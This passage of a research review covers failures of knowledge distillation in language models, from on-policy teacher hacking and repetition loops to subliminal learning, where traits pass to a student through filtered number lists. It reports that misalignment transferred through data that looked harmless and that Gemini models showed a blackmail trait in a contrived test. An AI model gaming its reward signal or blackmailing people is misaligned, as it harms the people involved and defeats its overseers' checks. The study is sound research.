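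To find out what the teachers were rewarding, Cui and colleagues took answers the students had written before distillation, ranked them by average advantage per token, and divided them into ten equal groups. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the higher-ranked groups contained more correct answers, and the answers were closer in length to the teacher's own. With Qwen3-4B, even the highest-ranked answers were almost never correct, and the higher-ranked groups contained more answers that were overlong, cut off or repetitive, so the bias was visible before training started. Two larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar pattern.

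The student learned these preferences too strongly. The researchers measured how training changed the log probability of the top tenth of answers relative to the bottom tenth. The gap grew to 0.07 in the successful run and to about 26 in the collapsed one, so the collapsed student had improved far more by the teacher's standard.

### What the successful student learned

Even the successful run seems to have taught the student little that it could not already do. Cui and colleagues gave the original and trained students 256 attempts at each AIME problem. The trained student was much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. A few problems appeared to be solvable only after distillation, but none still did after the researchers gave the original student 768 more attempts at each and checked the solutions by hand.

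By this count, the original student could solve 73 of the 90 problems. The trained student could solve 65, or 63 with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview as the teacher instead. These totals exaggerate the difference because only the original student received extra attempts, but they still provide no evidence that distillation made any new problem solvable.

The objective helps explain this. A token that the student chooses with probability q and the teacher with probability p contributes q · log(p / q) to the average advantage, and this contribution shrinks to zero as q does. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.0002, the contribution is only 0.0016. The student would choose the token about once every 5,000 times it reached the preceding prefix, so training on sampled tokens almost never reinforces it.

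Zu, Zhao and colleagues (*O2PD*, 2026) observed the same weakness in a version that compares the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at each position. At positions where fewer than 30% of these were also among the student's top 16, the average overlap rose only from 26.5% to 28.2% during training. Their remedy, overlap gating, uses a loss close to reverse KL where the overlap is high. Where the overlap is low, it uses a loss close to forward KL to draw the student towards tokens it neglects.

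### Two remedies for the collapse

If the collapse came from rewarding bad answers, removing those answers should prevent it without any change to the teacher. Cui and colleagues tested this in two ways. They used masking to leave every answer that reached the length limit out of the loss. They also tried a warm-up, starting the student from a version of Qwen3-1.7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions.

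| Teacher and student | Average accuracy on AIME and AMC problems |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, no remedy | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, masking | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, no remedy | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, masking | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no remedy | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, warm-up | 16.4% |

With masking, the Qwen3-4B student began to degenerate but then recovered, even though only about 10% of its answers still counted towards the loss. With the warm-up, it never degenerated, because it rarely wrote the kind of text the teacher overrated. The warmed-up student also started out more capable, so its higher score doesn't show that a warm-up is the better remedy. Masking helped least with the 8B teacher, where accuracy fell on two of the four test sets.

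These results support the explanation, since the teacher was the same in the runs that collapsed and the runs that recovered. However, they come from small models and one subject. Masking also only addresses failures that make answers too long, so it would miss a student that learned to write short, confident and wrong answers.

### Repetition loops

A teacher that never writes repetitive text can still score it highly because repetition is easy to predict. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied answers where a student got stuck in a loop, such as one that repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After enough repetitions, the teacher and student both predict another. In a loop of "You are a helpful assistant", the two models had the same most probable next token at every position, and the median KL divergence between them was 0.0004.

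To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers took the repeated phrase from such answers, built prefixes that contained it different numbers of times, and compared the models' predictions on the same continuation. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between their predictions 63-fold, and the teacher also became more certain. When the teacher continued the students' loops itself, always choosing its most probable token, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

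During ordinary on-policy distillation, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% on a fixed set of problems. Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking". Tiapkin and colleagues found that a student moved away from the truth when it trained too long on the same answers, and that fresh answers prevented this. In on-policy distillation, the fresh answers cause the problem, because the student can write prefixes on which the teacher agrees with it.

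Averaging the advantage over all tokens makes loops look even better. Suppose a student writes 500 tokens of ordinary reasoning with an average advantage of −0.3, then repeats a phrase for 7,500 tokens with an average advantage of −0.0004. Over the whole answer, the average is about −0.02. An answer that stopped after the reasoning would average −0.3 and rank far lower. This may be why the overlong answers in Cui and colleagues' experiment ranked so high before training.

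High agreement between teacher and student is therefore a poor guide to which positions are useful for training. Yu and colleagues trained one student only on the 60% of positions where the two models agreed most, and another only on the 20% where they agreed least. The first student scored 7.2% on mathematics problems and the second scored 14.6%.

### Continuing from the student's work

A loop is an extreme case, but a teacher can also go wrong on ordinary student text. Researchers test this by giving the teacher the first part of a student's solution and letting it finish the problem. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for two pairs of models on five sets of competition problems.

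| Share of the solution written by the student | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| All (the student alone) | 12.5% | 29.6% |

Some decline from the top row to the bottom one is inevitable, because in the bottom row the student has written everything and the accuracy is the student's own. Any solver would also do worse starting from a half-finished wrong solution than from a blank page. The researchers did not test the teachers on prefixes the teachers had written themselves, which would have shown how much of the decline comes from unfamiliar text and how much from the length or difficulty of the continuation.

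The prefixes do not seem to be the whole problem, because Qwen3-4B could learn to correctly complete many of the solutions it had failed on. After extra training on continuing student text, it reached 49.9% from the same half-finished solutions, although its accuracy from scratch fell by 6.6 points. Training a teacher to solve whole problems does not necessarily make it much better at continuing a student's solution. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), reinforcement learning on whole problems improved a teacher's accuracy at continuing student work by only half a percentage point, to 54.2%.

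The damage seems to come largely from prefixes that contain mistakes. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated students' correct and incorrect answers, and found that the teacher's accuracy dropped markedly when it had to continue from later points in incorrect answers. This is a problem for distillation because a student needs guidance most after it has made a mistake.

Zu and colleagues tested a teacher and its student on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Working alone, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 85.8% of them and the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it received longer prefixes from the student, while the student's rose as it received longer prefixes from the teacher. In training, computing the loss on only the first 20% of each answer's tokens gave better results than using all of them, and using only the last 20% gave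 worse results.

Less reliable advice later in the answer could explain this result, but the student also had more to learn near the start, where they measured the largest divergence between the models. Training on the opening also increased the models' agreement on the rest of the answer, which did not count towards the loss. With the strongest of the three teachers they tried, the student averaged 50.6% on seven mathematics tests when overlap gating was added, compared with 45.3% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

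A teacher's final accuracy is also only indirect evidence of how reliable its scores are. The teacher may give a high score to a sensible next token and still fail to finish the problem, or reach the right answer after giving high scores to some poor tokens.

### Teachers that prefer wrong answers

A more direct test compares the scores a teacher gives to right and wrong answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students write 16 answers to each question. For each answer, they computed log π_S(answer) − log π_T(answer), the sequence-level form of reverse KL. Distillation favours answers with lower values. The table shows how often a wrong answer had a lower value than a right answer to the same question. Random scores would give 50%. The student was Qwen3-1.7B for the Qwen teachers and Gemma-3-4B for the Gemma teachers.

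| Wrong answer preferred (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 37.9 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 36.7 | 31.9 | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro) | 47.6 | 50.4 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 59.7 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 37.5 |

On the graduate-level questions, the Qwen teachers preferred wrong answers more often than right ones, and the largest teacher was the worst. On the other tasks, a larger teacher usually helped, but by a few points at most. All the Gemma teachers did better than chance on every task, so the problem depends on the pair of models as well as the subject.

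These percentages reflect more than the teacher's probabilities. The score also includes the student's own probability for the answer, so a wrong answer can score highest because the student gave it a low probability. The score is also a sum over tokens that tends to grow with length, which gives short answers an advantage. Cui and colleagues averaged over tokens instead, which can favour long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict. Summing and averaging encourage different mistakes in the student, but neither method checks whether the answer is right.

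### The case for on-policy distillation

Despite these failures, on-policy distillation often works better in practice than training on the teacher's answers. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer a theoretical explanation. Foster and colleagues had assumed that the learner wants to copy the expert exactly as it is. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the available teacher is a noisy version of an ideal one, and that the student should match the ideal. At every prefix,

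teacher = (1 − η) · ideal teacher + η · noise

where η is the noise level.

If η is 5%, a 100-token text by this teacher has only a 0.6% chance of containing no noise. After the first noisy token, the rest of the text follows a prefix that the ideal teacher might never have produced, so clean examples of the later steps are rare. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of texts needed to learn from such data grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the text's length in tokens. For η = 5%, this factor is about 190 at 100 tokens and about 32,000 at 200.

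If the student writes the text and the teacher only labels it, the teacher's errors never enter the prefix. Each label may be wrong, but the teacher bases the next one on the student's text, so the noise averages out over many labels. The number of texts needed then provably grows at most with the square of the length, and under further conditions it does not depend on the length.

These guarantees apply to new variants of on-policy distillation called NAIL and NAILGUN. In the experiments, the main change was that the student always wrote its most probable token during training instead of sampling. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token. The NAIL students learned to do this perfectly, while students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation or on the teacher's answers learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions.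 With a noiseless teacher, training on its answers was the fastest method.

The second task used school-level word problems. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 270 million. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its temperature to 4, where it solved none of the problems. Only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything useful from this noisy teacher. At a temperature of 1, where the teacher solved 59.9% of the problems, all the on-policy methods clearly beat training on the teacher's answers.

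The theory assumes that the noise level is the same at every prefix, whoever wrote it. This is the assumption that the experiments with student prefixes call into question. The theorem for unknown noise makes it clear how much error is tolerable. Suppose the ideal teacher always chooses one correct token, and the noise never gives any single token a probability above ρ. The real teacher then gives the correct token at least 1 − η and any wrong token at most ηρ. The correct token is certain to come first if 1 − η > ηρ, or

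η(1 + ρ) < 1

Scattered errors easily satisfy this condition. If ρ is 0.01, the teacher can be wrong 98% of the time and the student can still identify the correct token from enough labels. But in a repetition loop, the teacher's errors all fall on the same token. Yu and colleagues found that the teacher's most probable continuation was another repetition in 93% of such cases. The condition fails in those cases, and more labels would only make the student more certain of the wrong token.

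## What goes wrong when the teacher knows or can do things the student cannot?

A teacher that makes no mistakes can still mislead a student if its answers depend on information or abilities the student lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a game in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. A player faces four doors. The first has a code lock and hides a reward of 1. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each round, hides a reward of 2, and the other two carry a penalty of 2.

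An expert who knows which of the three unlocked doors hides the reward of 2 always opens that door. A student that copies the expert without knowing where the reward is sees it open each of the three doors equally often, so the student learns to choose among them at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67. The student could have learned the code to the lock by trial and error and then earned 1 every round, but it can't learn this from the expert, who never touches the lock.

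### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Weihs and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator reproduces the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student. Let T be the teacher's distribution in one situation, T̄ that average, and q the student's distribution. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, split the distillation loss accordingly:

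average KL(T ‖ q) = average KL(T ‖ T̄) + average KL(T̄ ‖ q)

Training can reduce the second term to zero, but the first does not depend on q, so more demonstrations or a larger student would not reduce it. In the door game, T puts all its probability on one door and T̄ gives each of the three doors ⅓, so the first term is ln 3, or about 1.10.

DAgger, which has the teacher label situations the student got into, doesn't remove this term either. *RAIL* (2026) found that DAgger improved on plain imitation in simulated control tasks but left the information mismatch in place. In two of the tasks, students that learned from rewards alone beat those that imitated the teacher.

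An informed teacher also never demonstrates how to search for what it already knows. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, a goal lies at one end of a corridor and the student can see only a short distance. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the student sees one step ahead. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight there. A sensible student would walk towards one end and turn round if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The imitator has seen the expert go left and right equally often, so it moves at random until it can see an end, and takes about 91 steps on average.

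To fix this, they train an extra network to predict the teacher's action from the student's view. The student imitates the teacher where this network succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails.

### Causal confusion and hidden causes

Giving the student more information can make it perform worse, because recorded actions do not show why the teacher took them. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on and ignore pedestrians in the road. It would then predict the recorded driver's actions very well but drive badly.

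One cited experiment used a driving simulator to compare a network that saw the car's recent path with one that did not. The network that saw the path was better at predicting held-out expert actions, but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Some researchers attribute this kind of failure to the learner's own actions leading it into situations unlike those it trained on, rather than to the learner mistaking what causes the expert's actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation.

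A hidden cause can also make a model overconfident about its own guesses. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's records, but not given the prize's location, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is ½. The model treats its own choice as evidence, as if an informed expert had made it.

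*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) reports that the error is greatest when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's actions, for example when the expert is completely consistent and the environment is noisy. A language model trained on a well-informed teacher's text could make the same mistake by writing a guess and then reasoning from it as if it were known.

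### A teacher that has seen the solution

In self-distillation, where a model is its own teacher, the teacher's extra information is often a worked solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested how this information changes the teacher's answers. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it solved at most half the time, and counted how often its answers used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

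| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The answers did not only get shorter. Words of doubt also became rarer, falling from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to 5.

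Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| After 800 unguided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| After 800 solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so wrong labels cannot explain the collapse. The guided answers skipped the searching and checking that a model needs when it has no solution to consult. They were also about a sixth as long as the unguided ones, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length.

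On-policy training did not avoid the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, raised the model's AIME24 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, while on-policy self-distillation cut it by about 40%. The loss was about 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved an AIME problem about filling a grid with digits that the self-distilled model got wrong. The self-distilled model found that each column's digits add up to 9 and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, but it overlooked the condition that the top row must add up to 8, which leaves only 45 solutions.

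Giving the teacher less of the solution reduced the damage. Asking it to express more uncertainty helped only slightly, and updating the teacher during training made things worse, because each student became more confident and then served as the next teacher. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes the underlying trade-off for language-model agents, where extra information makes a teacher more capable but harder to follow. Its method keeps the informed teacher's predictions within a fixed KL divergence of an uninformed teacher's.

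### Does losing doubt cause the harm?

Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing doubt could itself cause the decline by penalising the ten words during reinforcement learning, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This suggests that losing these expressions contributes to the harm, but not that it causes all of it.

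Other experiments suggest that the count of doubtful words is a poor guide. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that informed teachers discouraged similar words both in set-ups that improved the student and in set-ups that harmed it. When the researchers removed or reduced the loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and became no more accurate. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), self-distillation increased the number of doubtful words, and wrong answers contained more of them than correct answers did. A student may need to check its work, but a high count can also mean that it is stuck.

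### Why the same method helps in chemistry

Earlier work had found that self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and mathematics results to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and a random tenth of them are used for testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems come from separate competitions.

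They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On unseen competition problems, self-distilled students trained on fewer problems did worse, and even those trained on the full set scored below the original model.

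The averaging argument offers a likely explanation. If the questions all follow a few patterns, the student can learn the information it would have gotten from the solution, which closes the information gap. Its confidence is then justified on those questions, but not on new kinds of questions.

### What the solution contributes

Giving a teacher model the solution to a problem greatly improves its own answers but does not necessarily make it better at teaching. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, selected problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times in a row. On new attempts, it succeeded 1% of the time without the solution and 64% with it. Having the solution also helped it recover from students' errors. But when three sizes of Qwen3 were given the solution and asked whether a student's partial answer was correct so far, they flagged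 only 13% to 26% of the partial answers that contained an error.

Students often did as well or better when their teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. For the 4B model, they scored 15 points higher with the problem-only teacher when both groups of students answered without a separate reasoning stage. The largest gains came when the teacher used its long reasoning mode and the student did not, which suggests that the student benefited more from the teacher's mode of reasoning than from the solution.

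Zhang and colleagues found that the same teachers and solutions improved students that wrote short, direct answers during training and harmed those that wrote long reasoning. This may explain why Kim and colleagues saw such large losses, since their worst-affected students already reasoned at length.

Even wrong solutions can help in the favourable set-up. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher solutions written by a larger model. Correct and incorrect solutions both raised the student's average score on three mathematics competitions by 1.95 points, because they changed the teacher's predictions in nearly the same way on most tokens. However, 69% of the students' answers hit the length limit before stating a final answer, so a wrong final answer in the teacher's solution had little chance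 to do harm.

### When the student can look for itself

The same mismatch occurs with images but is easier to repair there. Dai and colleagues studied students that see a whole photograph and learn from a teacher that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. That part takes up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Students trained with four published methods said "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. They had learned to answer as confidently as the teacher without seeing as clearly. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but one student used it on only 7% because the teacher never needed to zoom.

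The crop comes from the student's own image, so the student can obtain the teacher's view by zooming in. Dai and colleagues rewarded the student for choosing the right region and trained it to recognise when it needed to zoom in. A student with 4 billion parameters trained this way had an average accuracy on six tests 5.5 points higher than with ordinary distillation from a crop.

### Robust teachers and examples a student cannot learn

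A student may also receive the same inputs as the teacher but lack the capacity to use them. Adversarial training makes image classifiers robust to tiny changes designed to fool them. Small models often learn this robustness poorly, so developers distil larger robust models into them. However, a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 models with different methods and random seeds, and counted the images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10. A large teacher can therefore be confident and right about images that a small student cannot learn.

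For two classes, let p be the teacher's probability for the correct class and q the student's. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit is q − p. If the student cannot detect the feature that identifies an image, q starts near 0.5. A teacher that is also unsure gives p = 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. A confident teacher gives p ≈ 1 and a gradient of about −0.5. The student can then reduce its loss only by memorising accidental details of that image.

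Lee and Chung prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that this memorised noise eventually overpowers the robust feature the student has learned. Every training image has its own noise, so the student can match the teacher in training and still fail on new images, whereas in the door game it had to average because nothing distinguished one round from another. In Lee and Chung's experiments on real images, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable examples was a strong indicator of how robust its student would be.

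### Style without knowledge

Language models can also learn a teacher's style without gaining its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, as many developers were doing that year. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests found that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. They had copied its style but not its factual accuracy. A confident, well-organised style appears in every answer, so a student can easily learn it from examples, but most facts appear rarely or never.

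Later students learned more than style from text that included the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's written reasoning, solved more than half of the AIME24 problems before Kim and colleagues retrained it. But good reasoning from a stronger model doesn't always help. When Radevski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on a larger model's correct solutions, its average on the three competitions fell by 5.65 points from 61.1%. Training on incorrect solutions to the same problems raised the average by 0.56 points, so errors in the solutions cannot explain the loss. Qwen3-4B already reasoned well, and imitation may have replaced its own approach with one it used less effectively.

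## Can a student pick up traits from data that do not show them?

A reader can at least see an imitated style in the training text. A student can also acquire a trait from text in which no reader can find it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name and demonstrated it with owls and numbers:

1. They told a language model in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
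2. The teacher continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded every answer that contained anything else.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt.
4. They asked this student about its favourite animal.

The student became much more likely to name owls. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not create the preference by itself.

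Harmful traits also passed to students in this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

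Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filters might have left related references in the data. Cloud and colleagues searched for such references by reading examples and by asking language models to classify them, and neither method worked reliably. They also found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of students based on the same model, but not of students based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint about owls, the Qwen2.5 students should have been able to learn from it too.

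### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The proof is short when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

1. Both models start with weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small step Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀), where L is a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger and ε is the size of the step.
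2. For any input x, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. The teacher's step changes its outputs on x by about JΔ.
3. The student still has the old outputs, so the gap between the two models is also JΔ. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ.
4. The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's step is ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖². This is a squared length, so it is never negative.
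5. Because Δ points in the direction that lowers L, a small enough step by the student does not raise L either.

The input x could be a list of numbers or a picture of random noise. The student moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's step changed the outputs on x at all.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this produces a trait. Its score for owls is u + v, its score for a certain number is v, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its owl score becomes 0.2 and its number score becomes 0.1. Training the student only on the number score raises v to 0.1 and leaves u at 0, so its owl score rises to 0.1, half of the teacher's. If the owl score were u − v, the same change in v would lower it to −0.1. In a neural network, the starting weights determine how the outputs are connected, which is why the proof requires both models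 to start with the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits that had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the teacher's starting weights learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images that were not digits, and could then classify digits. By contrast, Hinton and colleagues' student, which recognised threes without training on any, had trained on other digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the effect should weaken when the extra outputs are far fewer than the internal features that feed them, because they then reflect little of what the teacher learned.

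The theorem covers a single small step, while real students take many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only near the shared starting weights. As the teacher moves further from them, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but a student trained for many steps may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from digit classifiers that the student's steps can stay aligned with the trait during longer training. The owl experiment also differs from the theorem because the teacher got its preference from a prompt rather than a change to its weights, and the student saw only the numbers the teacher chose, not its full outputs. Cloud and colleagues obtained similar results with fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to what the theorem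 describes.

### Are shared starting weights necessary?

The theorem proves that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer under its conditions, but it does not cover models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues' experiments suggested that transfer fails between such models. The exception was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think came from the same earlier version.

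In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo reported that traits transferred between models without shared starting weights. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models for which they could vary the starting weights and the pretraining data separately. Students trained on numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal, while control students trained on numbers from models without one. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

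| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are far higher than chance, so shared weights are not necessary, but they make a large difference. The median gain between unrelated Pythia models was less than a fortieth of the gain within one model, and the largest gains between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability. The advantage of a shared model was smaller in OLMo, where the gain was 9.6 points with a shared model and 2.5 points between models that shared neither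 weights nor data.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random according to them. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had earlier shuffled numbers across a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's answers, which kept each number's overall frequency but destroyed the order, and most of the transfer disappeared.

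Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the researchers had screened the students' text for mentions of bears. The training signal still contained them, because it included the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among an ordinary model's. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer within one model fell sharply but did not vanish, and transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million almost disappeared. A developer who inspects only the text in on-policy distillation therefore misses much of what the teacher supplies.

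### Steering vectors and noise

Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations. When they cancelled this change while the teacher wrote the numbers used for training, students acquired almost none of the trait. Students acquired the trait when the researchers removed the prompt and added the change directly. The students had developed a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the trait.

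This account helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B, and the four whose vectors had no effect on the model's stated preferences did not transfer. The account also offers a reason why transfer between models is weak. A vector for cats affects answers about animals in any model where it works, but its side effects on numbers are specific to each model, so another model can't recover the cat vector from the numbers.

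Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether these side effects are accidents of a network's weights. If they are, adding random noise to the weights should create more of them and strengthen the transfer. If they reflect something the model has learned, such as a link between cats and nine lives, noise should obscure them. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

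Accidental links between traits and numbers do not seem to be the whole explanation. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the output of teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals, and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained. The teacher's favourite gained the most in 24.7% of 900 tests, compared with the 3.3% that a random ranking would give. Some other answer gained more in the rest. Related answers tended to rise together, and a teacher that liked emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. If the links were purely accidental, there would be little reason for similar traits to produce similar students.

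The evidence for the steering-vector account is also mixed. Hadley and Gultepe found the structure it predicts in students of teachers steered with a vector, but not in students of prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues did find it in students of prompted teachers, mostly in other models.

The effect also depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise saw transfer only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues then produced it in a small Pythia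 model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so neither condition is always necessary. Even within the Llama 3.1 family, results differ. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe's students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

### Traits passed between Gemini models

A preference for owls is harmless, and researchers had planted it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published experiments on three unwanted traits that had appeared in its own Gemini models:

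- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived test, the model finds compromising information about someone and uses it as a threat.

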